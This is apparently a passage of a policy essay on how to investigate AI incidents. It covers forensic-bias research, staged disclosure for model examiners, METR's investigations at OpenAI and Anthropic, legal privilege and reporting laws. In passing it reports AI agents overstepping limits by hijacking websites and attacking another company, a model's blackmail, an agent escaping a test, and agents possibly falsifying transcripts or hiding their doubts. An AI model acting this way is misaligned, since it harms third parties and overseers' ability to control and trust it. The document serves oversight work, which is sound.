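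In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify it. The FBI's computer search produced 20 candidates, and an examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and an expert appointed by the court also confirmed the match. But Spanish police identified the real source as an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

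The examiners did not know that Mayfield is Muslim when they declared the match, according to a 2006 report by the OIG, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, so religious prejudice did not lead them to it. They were biased by Mayfield's print, which they needed to do their job. It was unusually similar to the print from Madrid, with as many as 10 corresponding points. After finding these, the examiners began reasoning backwards, looking at Mayfield's clear print and then "finding" the same details in murky parts of the Madrid print.

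Case information may have mattered later, when the Spanish laboratory told the FBI on 13 April that the prints didn't match. By then the FBI's examiners had learned that Mayfield was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One admitted that the laboratory might have looked at the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from advertisements. The OIG concluded that this information probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match, though the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence mattered more.

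The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and investigators disagreed about whether this had affected the check. Some members of an international panel called the check "tainted". The OIG found no compelling evidence that knowing the colleague's conclusion had caused the error, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without any pressure to agree with a colleague. But the court had appointed the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the FBI's answer. The expert's mistake is therefore weak evidence that knowing the answer did no harm.

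Model examiners could easily make a similar error. The natural language autoencoder descriptions of Mythos 5's activations were often ambiguous. Someone who already believed the model was hiding its doubts could reread them and find support, much as the FBI's examiners found extra details in a blurred print. The OIG recommended that fingerprint examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's, and that the FBI introduce blind checks.

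### How general the problem is

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) supports the general finding. It describes an experiment in which participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They judged a candidate to look more like the criminal if they had read that the candidate had committed similar crimes, or if the software had given the candidate a high similarity score. The researchers assigned both kinds of information at random, so the experiment is better evidence of cause than the DNA study. It also suggests that a suspicion score from an automated monitor could bias model examiners who see it before they read the transcript.

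*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines found an effect of confirmation bias, but describes the research as in its infancy. That count doesn't show how many studies found no effect, or how large the effect usually is.

Thompson argues that examiners can't just decide to ignore what they have heard, because people have little insight into what influences their judgements. In one consumer experiment, shoppers strongly preferred whichever pair of socks was furthest to the right, but they denied that position had affected them and said they had chosen on quality. An examiner's sincere assurance that the investigators' theory had no influence is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

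### Why model examiners still need context

The main objection to blind testing is that examiners also make errors when they know too little. This objection is stronger for AI models than for fingerprints, because a model's behaviour depends on its prompt, while a fingerprint stays the same whatever else was happening at the scene. Removing a single instruction from the prompt eliminated most of Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail, so an examiner who tested the model without that instruction would have been studying different behaviour.

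A model examiner needs the prompt, but not the investigators' opinion of it. Thompson recommends that a case manager, who knows the whole case, pass on only the facts that are relevant to the test. A fingerprint examiner might learn what surface a print came from but not that the suspect had confessed. A model examiner would get the exact prompt, tool results and settings from the start, but wouldn't need to know how much money clients had lost, which company would be liable or what the investigators suspected.

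Model examiners often have to read transcripts to work out what to test, so they can't always stay blind to the case. A team can have one person read everything and design the tests, and another run them and grade the results without knowing which version of the model or prompt produced each one.

Anthropic isolated one step in this way by having separate copies of Mythos 5 judge each tool output on its own. The copies never saw the original model's long argument that everything was simulated, so it couldn't influence their judgments.

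Some forensic scientists object to limiting what examiners are told, because doctors use all the available information to reach a diagnosis. Thompson replies that an examiner is more like the specialist who reads a scan. In one study, experts reading heart scans produced many more false positives when they knew the patient's history and other test results. The doctor can combine the specialist's reading with the history afterwards. In an AI company, whoever decides whether to withdraw or retrain the model has the doctor's role and should see everything.

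### How staged disclosure works

Examiners need some information that also biases them, such as Mayfield's fingerprint. They can receive it later through staged disclosure, in which an examiner gets case information in a fixed order and writes down findings before each new release.

Forensic scientists first proposed a version of this, called sequential unmasking, for DNA analysis. The analyst examines the crime-scene sample alone and records which genetic profiles its contributors could have. Next, the analyst learns the profiles of the victim and anyone else whose DNA would be there innocently, and records what the remaining contributors' profiles could be. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording both sets of conclusions.

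Under this procedure, analysts could still change their earlier findings as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) considers this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. A complete ban would be too strict, since new information can expose a genuine mistake. The paper's version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, allows changes within limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

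The laboratory could also base the limits on revising a finding on how confident the examiner was in it. The examiner would record how sure they are of each finding before seeing the next piece of information. They could revise a tentative finding fairly easily, but revising a confident one would trigger a blind review by someone else, or the laboratory might forbid it. Dror and colleagues proposed these options but did not test which works best.

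Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the approach to expert decisions in general, because the order in which people receive information can change their conclusions. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners should see only information relevant to their task and should start with the evidence itself. LSU-E then puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant of the remaining information first.

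These criteria can conflict. A model's chain of thought is highly relevant, but it is also the model's own account of events and can persuade the reader, as METR noticed with its analysis agents. An examiner could therefore read the actions and tool results first and the reasoning afterwards.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying LSU-E to real cases. But *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a 2026 review, finds it unclear how the method would work at crime scenes, where investigators must act on incomplete information. Responders will probably face the same problem in the first hours of an AI incident. Those who need to stop an agent shouldn't wait for a case manager to release the facts in order. Staged disclosure is better suited to the later tests on the model.

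### A handover for the financial-advice case

In the invented case of the assistant that steered a firm's clients towards a fraudulent product, the investigators might suspect that someone poisoned its fine-tuning data, and the provider might ask an examiner to test the model. The plan below adapts staged disclosure from the forensic procedures to that test.

First, the case manager prepares five models and labels them A to E in random order:

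- **Two copies of the deployed model.** They should behave alike apart from random variation. If the examiner reports a large difference between them, something is wrong with the test or the grading.
- **The model before fine-tuning.** If it also steers clients, the fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation.
- **A copy fine-tuned without the suspect examples.** If the steering disappears, the examples probably contributed to it.
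- **A copy that the provider has deliberately trained to promote a different product.** This checks that the test can detect steering at all.

The design resembles an evidence line-up, which *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes as a way to reduce bias by making examiners find the right match among decoys. Before anyone sees results, the case manager also defines steering in writing, for example as recommending a product that doesn't meet the client's stated needs. The examiner then works through five stages.

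| Stage | What the examiner receives | What the examiner writes down before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The five coded models, the exact system prompt, tool descriptions and settings, and a set of ordinary client requests | How often each model steers, which models differ, and how confident the examiner is |
| 2 | Recorded contexts from the incident, cut off just before the model's reply, and from normal sessions. Each comes in two coded versions, with and without the suspect retrieval entry where it appears | The steering rate for each combination of model and version |
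| 3 | Full transcripts, with the actions and tool results first and the chain of thought second | Possible explanations, what each predicts, and the tests that would tell them apart |
| 4 | The timeline, policy-check logs and model update history, without the investigators' opinions about the cause | The results of those tests, and any change to earlier findings with the reason |
| 5 | The investigators' theory, the training-data attribution scores and the identity of each coded model | Where the examiner agrees or disagrees, as an addition to the earlier findings |

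The examiner has the real prompt from the start and the real contexts by the second stage, which answers the strongest part of the objection about context. The attribution scores come last because they point directly at the suspect examples. An examiner who saw them first might spend all their time on poisoned data and never look properly at the retrieval entry.

If the case manager discovers at stage 4 that the examiner received the wrong version of the system prompt, the examiner should rerun the tests with the right one and keep both sets of results. If the examiner wants to change a confident finding after reading the timeline, a second examiner who hasn't seen the timeline should first repeat the test behind it.

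The blinding won't be perfect, because a model without the fine-tuning may have a noticeably different writing style, and a model's output sometimes includes its name. The case manager can remove names and, at the end of stage 4, ask the examiner to guess which model was which. If the guesses are much better than chance, and the test results alone don't explain why, readers should treat the test as only partly blind.

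This procedure would be excessive for a minor fault because the provider has to train two extra models and each stage takes time. A small team could still get part of the benefit by recording predictions before the tests and hiding the labels from whoever grades the results.

### How much a biased test is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows the harm an examiner's expectations can do. Suppose that before anyone looks at the evidence, a fault in the model and some other cause are equally likely, so the odds are 1:1. The records are three times as likely if the model is at fault as if the cause is something else, which raises the odds of a model fault to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

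Now the examiner tests the model. A positive result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

An examiner who has not heard the investigators' theory detects 80% of real faults and wrongly reports a fault in 10% of cases without one. Hearing the theory makes an examiner more inclined to see a fault, so the first rate rises to 90% and the second to 40%.

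| | Blind examiner | Examiner who expects a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a fault when there is one | 80% | 90% |
| Reports a fault when there isn't one | 10% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 8 | 2.25 |
| Odds after a positive result | 24:1 | 6.75:1 |
| Probability that the model is at fault | 96% | 87% |

The informed examiner misses fewer real faults, but their positive result is much weaker evidence of a fault. The chance that the model is not at fault is 4% after a positive result from the blind examiner and about 13% after one from the informed examiner. A company that would withdraw the model only if at least 90% sure it was at fault could act on the blind examiner's result but not on the informed examiner's.

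The worse error is to treat the informed result as independent. If the records favour a fault by 3:1 and the test normally favours one by 8:1, the decision-maker multiplies the two and gets 24:1. But the examiner had already used the records to interpret the test, so this counts part of the evidence twice. The right figure is 6.75:1. In the extreme case, an examiner who always agreed with the investigators would report a fault every time. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the odds would stay at 3:1 however confident the report sounded.

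Thompson describes a real case of this kind. A Texas court convicted Josiah Sutton of rape after the victim identified him and an analyst reported that DNA evidence did not exclude him. The identification and the DNA result seemed to confirm each other, but the analyst knew about the identification before doing the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA testing showed that Sutton was innocent.

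In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) uses the term "bias snowball" for what happens when each person influenced by earlier evidence goes on to influence others. He reports that in 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew them. A company could apply the same rule to its incident reports and describe a test as confirmation only if the examiner didn't know what result to expect.

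Using the records can make an examiner more accurate. With the rates in the table, and records that favour a fault by 3:1, the informed and blind examiners are both right 82.5% of the time. If the records favoured a fault by 9:1 and the rates stayed the same, the informed examiner would be right 87% of the time and the blind one 81%. An examiner can become more accurate by using other evidence and yet give the decision-maker less new information, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox.

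*The criminalist's paradox as a counterexample to the principle of total evidence* (2025) argues that the paradox conflicts with the principle that people should use all relevant information when drawing a conclusion. In practice the conflict is limited, because the examiner only has to leave some of the evidence out of the test, and the decision-maker still uses all of it.

Blinding also doesn't make two findings fully independent. If an agent falsified part of a transcript, both the investigators' timeline and any rerun that starts from that transcript could be wrong. They might point to the same false cause even if the examiner had never heard the investigators' theory, and then even 24:1 would be too high. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends collecting lines of evidence that aren't open to the same errors. In the financial-advice case, the ordinary client requests in stage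 1 help because they don't come from the incident's records.

### Whether AI investigators have this bias

None of the studies described here measured contextual bias in people or AI agents who investigate models, so its size is unknown. The benefit of blinding depends on that size. If examiners' expectations raised the rates in the example only from 80% and 10% to 82% and 12%, a positive result would still give a probability of about 95%, and elaborate precautions would hardly be worth the delay. METR's observation about its analysis agents suggests that AI investigators can be influenced by what they read, but METR didn't test how a theory about the case would change their findings.

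Researchers could measure the bias fairly directly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests testing investigators on pairs of cases in which a model takes the same bad action, once deliberately and once by mistake. In one rough version, a model must repay a friend but also has instructions to secretly send money to an almost identical address. In the innocent case, a model simply repays the friend, and the researchers then replace the friend's address with the almost identical one throughout the record. Both transcripts then show a payment to the same address, though only the first model did anything wrong.

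The post proposes using these pairs to test whether investigators can tell the two apart. To measure contextual bias, researchers could also give a randomly chosen half of the investigators a memo saying that the incident team suspects deliberate misconduct. The difference in false positives between the two groups would show how much the memo influenced those who received it.

If the memo raised the false positive rate from 10% to 40%, about 30 innocent cases per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 per group. Reviewing that many cases would be a lot of work for human experts, but AI investigators could do it relatively cheaply. Researchers could also start a fresh copy of the AI for each case, with no memory of the memo or of earlier cases. The results would apply only to the AI investigators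 tested, so researchers would still need a smaller study of human examiners.

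## Which organisation should carry out each task

A company can withhold the investigators' theory from its own model examiner, but the investigators and the examiner still work for the company whose model caused the incident. An outside examiner doesn't have that conflict of interest, but usually arrives later, knows the model less well and depends on the company for access.

There are four main ways to assign the work. The ratings below are judgements based on the 2026 incidents and older practice in other fields.

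| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Confidentiality | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer does both tasks | None | Best knowledge of the model and its training | Days for a first account | Secrets stay inside, but so may findings | Weights stay where they are |
| Outsiders study the records and the developer keeps the model | Partial, since outsiders can't test the developer's explanation | Good on transcripts, weak on training | Weeks | Needs an agreement on redactions | Weights stay where they are |
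| Outsiders do both tasks | High, if the developer can't veto findings | Few organisations have the skills | Weeks or months | Outsiders learn training secrets | Depends on where the outsiders run the model |
| A public body investigates with an independent laboratory | Highest, if it has its own legal powers | It has to hire or borrow specialists | Slow to set up | The law can set the rules | Depends on the laboratory, which would attract attackers |

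### When the developer investigates itself

Anthropic completed the searches, reruns and training comparisons behind its September assessment in only seven weeks. An outside team would have needed much of that time to learn how the systems worked. Anthropic also withdrew its July claims about what Claude believed, which shows that a company can correct itself in public.

A developer that investigates itself decides what to look for, when to stop and whether to tell anyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, which carries a Reuters report, describes how rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, so outsiders who hadn't heard of the incident couldn't ask to investigate it.

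Preparing for an outside investigation can also improve the developer's own work, as it did when Anthropic came across its fourth incident.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR reached their agreement on 29 July 2026, and METR published its report on 26 August. The investigators had six days on site and seven agreed questions to answer. Six of the questions closely matched ones METR had already published in its general proposal for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed.

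The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The team therefore mostly investigated the incident, with some study of the agents' reasoning. Without access to the main model, it could do very little model forensics.

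OpenAI could also redact any non-public information in the report except the general scope and terms, which it agreed at the start to let METR describe. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and parts of METR's method for estimating how much activity container resets had erased.

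To guard against misleading cuts, METR negotiated a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions, beyond what the text notes. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. Without this statement, readers would have to guess how much was missing. But it covers only what mattered to METR's conclusions, which concern only the seven questions OpenAI had agreed to. It would not cover a fact about training that was important to the public but irrelevant to those questions.

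OpenAI's feedback on successive drafts went beyond redactions, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR had not seen it in advance and had no mandate to check it.

### The critics and METR's reply

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation of OpenAI on 9 September. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, he objected in his letter that METR's team could not query the model behind most of the attack and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it. He mainly accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR's report could not settle that because its scope did not include what OpenAI's staff knew and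 when.

Other commentators argued against calling the report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite METR back. METR's own account partly supports them. In a footnote, METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it does not want to discourage them from sharing information about misalignment. The investigators knew that a harsh report might lead developers to keep outsiders away next time, and this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR says it still stands by its substantive conclusions.

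This admission deserves credit, but honest investigators can't solve the problem it describes by themselves. As long as the developer decides who gets access, investigators may lose future access over any critical sentence they write. The pressure would be greatest on questions of emphasis, such as whether to call a failure reckless or unfortunate, where readers can't easily detect it.

In OpenAI's favour, it gathered the wider set of transcripts, which made its agents look worse. It could have let METR publish the weaker report with a caveat about the missing transcripts. The restrictions therefore don't show that OpenAI was hiding the incident, but readers had no way to make it equally open about the questions it excluded.

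METR did not take payment, although it accepted computing credits from OpenAI. METR says it runs on donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest that it can't remove. It lists commitments of about $71 million over six months in its updates, so it probably doesn't need any one company's money. But it needs the companies' models and data, which donors can't provide.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

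Anthropic announced a broader agreement on 9 September. METR would have eight weeks, which the two organisations could agree to extend, and Anthropic wrote that it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The investigation covers all four incidents, including the one Anthropic had studied least.

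The workloads differ even more than the time available. At OpenAI, three people had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, so METR's team should be able to read the central evidence closely without delegating most of the reading to AI agents.

The Decoder's account of METR's July proposal lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. Neither company's announced terms clearly provide all of that access.

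| What METR asks for | At OpenAI | At Anthropic, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved, in situations like the incident | Only the public model, which drove about 5% of the agents | Not specified |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete for the main message board, by the third visit | Yes, including transcripts from other periods |
| Interviews with staff | Yes, with researchers | Yes, and staff may share confidential information |
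| Searching the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents | No | Not specified |
| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | No | Not specified |

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Reviewing an investigation takes far fewer resources than leading one, and it would suit the retraining experiments, which only the developer has the equipment to run. The independent researchers could specify the comparison in advance and check the results.

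METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Anthropic incidents yet. Its list of updates on 23 November included reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but nothing on the incidents. Its home page on 5 December did not feature an incident report either, though it shows only selected work. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. An extension or a round of redactions could easily explain the delay. Until the report appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the wider terms produced better answers.

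METR's relationship with Anthropic has meanwhile become closer. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 16 October that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees, for safety reviews. This should help METR work faster and with more expertise. It also means that METR investigates Anthropic's incidents, reviews its risk reports and works inside its systems, while doing similar work for Anthropic's main rival. METR would find it awkward to report that an incident had exposed a flaw it missed in an earlier review. Having a second organisation able to do this work would reduce that problem.

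### Keeping the weights secure

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit outside access, because the weights of a leading model are worth stealing and an investigator's systems may be easier to break into than the developer's. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and that attackers later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case. The incidents suggest that attackers already consider such organisations worth attacking.

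Within METR, six levels of confidentiality limit who learns what. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules protect information that staff remember or write down, but they would not be enough to protect a copy of the weights.

Outside examiners can work on a model while the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets them choose the prompts, edits and number of reruns. To stop the developer from substituting another model, the examiners can check the weights against a hash that an outside party has held since the incident. The developer might still learn what the examiners are testing by watching its own servers, so it should log their work without showing it to the team under investigation. With these precautions, outsiders can do both tasks at little more risk to the weights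 than if they only read transcripts.

A developer's confidential methods are harder to protect than its model weights, because an examiner who searches training data or compares checkpoints learns how the developer builds its models and keeps that knowledge afterwards. Restricting examiners from working for competitors would help, but it would also shrink an already small group of qualified people.

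### Crime laboratories and crash investigators

Other fields have argued for decades about whether investigators and examiners should share an employer, and two American institutions seem to give opposite answers.

In 2009, at the request of Congress, the US National Academies published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a review of crime laboratories. Most public laboratories belonged to police forces or other law enforcement agencies. The review warned that this arrangement could put pressure on scientists and affect which work got funding. It recommended that Congress pay states and cities to take laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors.

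The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every US civil aviation accident, does both the investigation and the forensic analysis. Its field investigators collect wreckage and interview witnesses, and its laboratory in Washington reads the flight recorders. Few people in aviation argue for moving the laboratory to a separate organisation.

The two positions are compatible, because the National Academies' concern was that an examiner would answer to someone with a stake in the result. Police want a conviction, so a police laboratory has a reason to find a match. The NTSB does not operate, build or regulate aircraft, and it can't fine anyone. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the government's own regulators. An NTSB engineer who reads a recorder works for the same agency as the field investigators,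 but that agency has no stake in the result.

A developer that runs both tasks is like the police laboratory but has the opposite incentive, because it would prefer that its model not be at fault. Moving the examiners to another department would help only if that department didn't answer to the executives responsible for the model. A public body that ran both tasks would be closer to the NTSB. It would still need to protect its examiners from contextual bias, but it could do that with internal rules on who sees which information and when.

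Experience with crime laboratories suggests that independence helps but isn't sufficient. Houston's police department ran the laboratory that tested the DNA in the Josiah Sutton case. In 2014 the city moved its forensic work to a separate organisation, which began slipping mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work to measure their errors. Washington, D.C., made its laboratory independent of the police in 2012, but the laboratory lost its accreditation in 2021 after prosecutors accused its managers of concealing mistakes in firearms cases. An independent laboratory still has its own reputation to protect, so it also needs outside checks.

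The NTSB is also not fully separate from industry. Under its party system, it invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to contribute experts, because they know the equipment best, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties help to gather facts and may propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and the board decides the probable cause. In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), the research institute RAND warned that parties facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest, and recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts.

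The party system could suit AI incidents well, because the developer's staff would explain how the harness or the training worked without controlling the conclusions. The NTSB also controls what the parties publish. After Boeing gave journalists unreleased details in June 2024 about the investigation of a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. At OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators needed the company's permission to publish.

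The analogy with aviation has limits. An airliner crash is hard to hide, but an AI agent can break out of a test without outsiders noticing. Investigators can take a flight recorder to a laboratory, and it holds a fairly objective record that the pilots didn't write. Much of the evidence about an AI agent is its own reasoning, and the rest may be on servers that the developer or the agent can alter. The NTSB can recruit from a large profession of aviation engineers, whereas most people who know how to examine leading AI models work for the companies that build them.

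### How lawyers affect what investigators write

An investigation's findings can end up in court, so companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating a security breach. US law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Either protection can allow the company to withhold a report that explains the logs, but the underlying facts aren't protected, so a plaintiff can still ask for the logs themselves.

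A 2020 ruling against Capital One, an American bank, shows a limit of the protection. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to respond to incidents. After a hacker stole data on about 106 million people, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do essentially the same work but report to them. When customers sued, the bank refused to hand over Mandiant's report, but the court ordered it to do so.

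A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order. The bank would have commissioned a very similar report even if nobody had sued, so it did not commission the report because of the prospect of litigation. It had first paid Mandiant from a budget for business-critical expenses, and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

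Companies have tried to avoid this result with a dual-track inquiry, in which one team investigates for ordinary business reasons and another helps the lawyers prepare for litigation. The retailer Target used two separate teams from Verizon after hackers stole card data from it, and in 2015 a Minnesota court protected most of the lawyers' track from disclosure. Clark Hill, a law firm, claimed to have done the same after a breach. In 2021 a federal court in Washington found little sign that the supposed business investigation had produced anything comparable to the lawyers' report, and ordered the firm to hand that report over.

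An AI developer might use a separate track for each task, with its security team writing an ordinary timeline and its lawyers commissioning the reruns and the study of activations. The public would then learn what the model did but not why. The engineers could also be denied the findings, since lawyers have reason to restrict who sees a finding they want to keep privileged. Each team would probably also miss errors that it could have found by comparing the records with the model tests.

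The Capital One reasoning may make this division hard to sustain. A developer has to know why its model misbehaved before it can retrain the model or release the next one, so it would need most of the tests with or without a lawsuit. No court appears to have ruled on the question for AI models. A safer division would put both tasks on the ordinary track and keep only legal advice, such as an assessment of liability, on the lawyers' track.

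Narrow protection can also discourage investigators from putting their findings in writing. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people across the industry for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often tell breach investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all. If developers responded to the same risk in the same way, examiners would report their results by telephone and other laboratories could learn nothing from them.

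Sharing a document with an outsider such as METR could also waive attorney-client privilege, though work-product protection usually survives unless the disclosure makes it much easier for an opponent to get the document. OpenAI already faces litigation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack, seeking an injunction to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

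Congress barred parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board can therefore state a probable cause without deciding who pays. Victims can still sue, because they can obtain the facts and hire their own experts. A similar rule for AI incidents would remove one of developers' better reasons for refusing an independent investigation.

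### What developers must report and investigate

The laws now in force concentrate on reporting and, as LaRoche argues of the American ones, leave the investigation largely open.

California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois requires both incident reports and a yearly audit. An annual audit might show that a developer handles incidents badly, but it is a poor substitute for an investigation while the evidence is fresh.

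Reporting thresholds exclude many of the most instructive incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain why. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under these definitions, about 700 agents could attack another company without anyone being required to tell the state.

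In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for a first report. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also asks for a root-cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. A developer could supply most of that from its records without rerunning the model.

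GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But it also notes that the EU rules don't require an independent external investigation, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 allows but does not oblige it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or by further technical means, including source code. These powers could support the fourth arrangement, in which a public body is in charge and an outside laboratory runs the tests. However, an incident does not automatically trigger an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission would have to decide case by case whether the conditions for one were met.

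### GovAI's proposals

GovAI recommends seven changes to reporting rules in the US states and the EU. Two would widen reporting duties to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and both would help with cases like the fourth Anthropic incident, which happened during a test and went unnoticed for months.

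Another proposal would require an independent investigation of every sufficiently serious incident or near miss. This would remove the main weakness of METR's voluntary agreements, which is that the developer chooses whether outsiders investigate. Lawmakers would still have to decide who picks the investigators and who controls redactions. The requirement would achieve little if the developer could choose and pay a friendly firm.

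Another proposal would require developers to make it easier to attribute an agent's actions to its source. Reliable attribution would have helped Hugging Face reach OpenAI sooner. A further proposal would have the law specify what data developers must preserve as evidence.

GovAI also wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection if they reported incidents early and candidly. This could encourage disclosure, but the protection should not cover liability for the harm itself. Otherwise, a company whose carelessness led to an attack on a third party could avoid paying for the damage by reporting it quickly. The last proposal would require developers to plan repairs, have someone check that they made them, and share the lessons across the industry. Whoever checks the repairs would need to do some model forensics.

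Investigators must set priorities because there are so many incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. If each investigation took eight weeks, one team would need almost seven years to complete them one after another. A sensible law would therefore set a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for a full independent investigation. It could also require investigations of a random sample of minor cases, so that developers couldn't avoid scrutiny by describing every incident as minor.

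### Federal bills and a public investigator

By December 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills to create several bodies that could investigate AI incidents, but none had become law. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act comes closest to the aviation model. The president would appoint the board's five members with the Senate's approval. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board would have no regulatory role but could issue subpoenas. It would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, critics of the present system say companies' conflicts of interest should disqualify them from controlling these investigations.

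A rival House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act of 18 November, would place a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, would have no enforcement power and could not assign civil or criminal liability. A board inside CISA could draw on the agency's security staff from the start. But it might have to judge CISA's own advice or response, the kind of conflict that Congress removed when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation.

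The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board is another reason to prefer a separate body established by statute. President Biden created the board by executive order in 2021, within the Department of Homeland Security. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a report that severely criticised Microsoft's security failures. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

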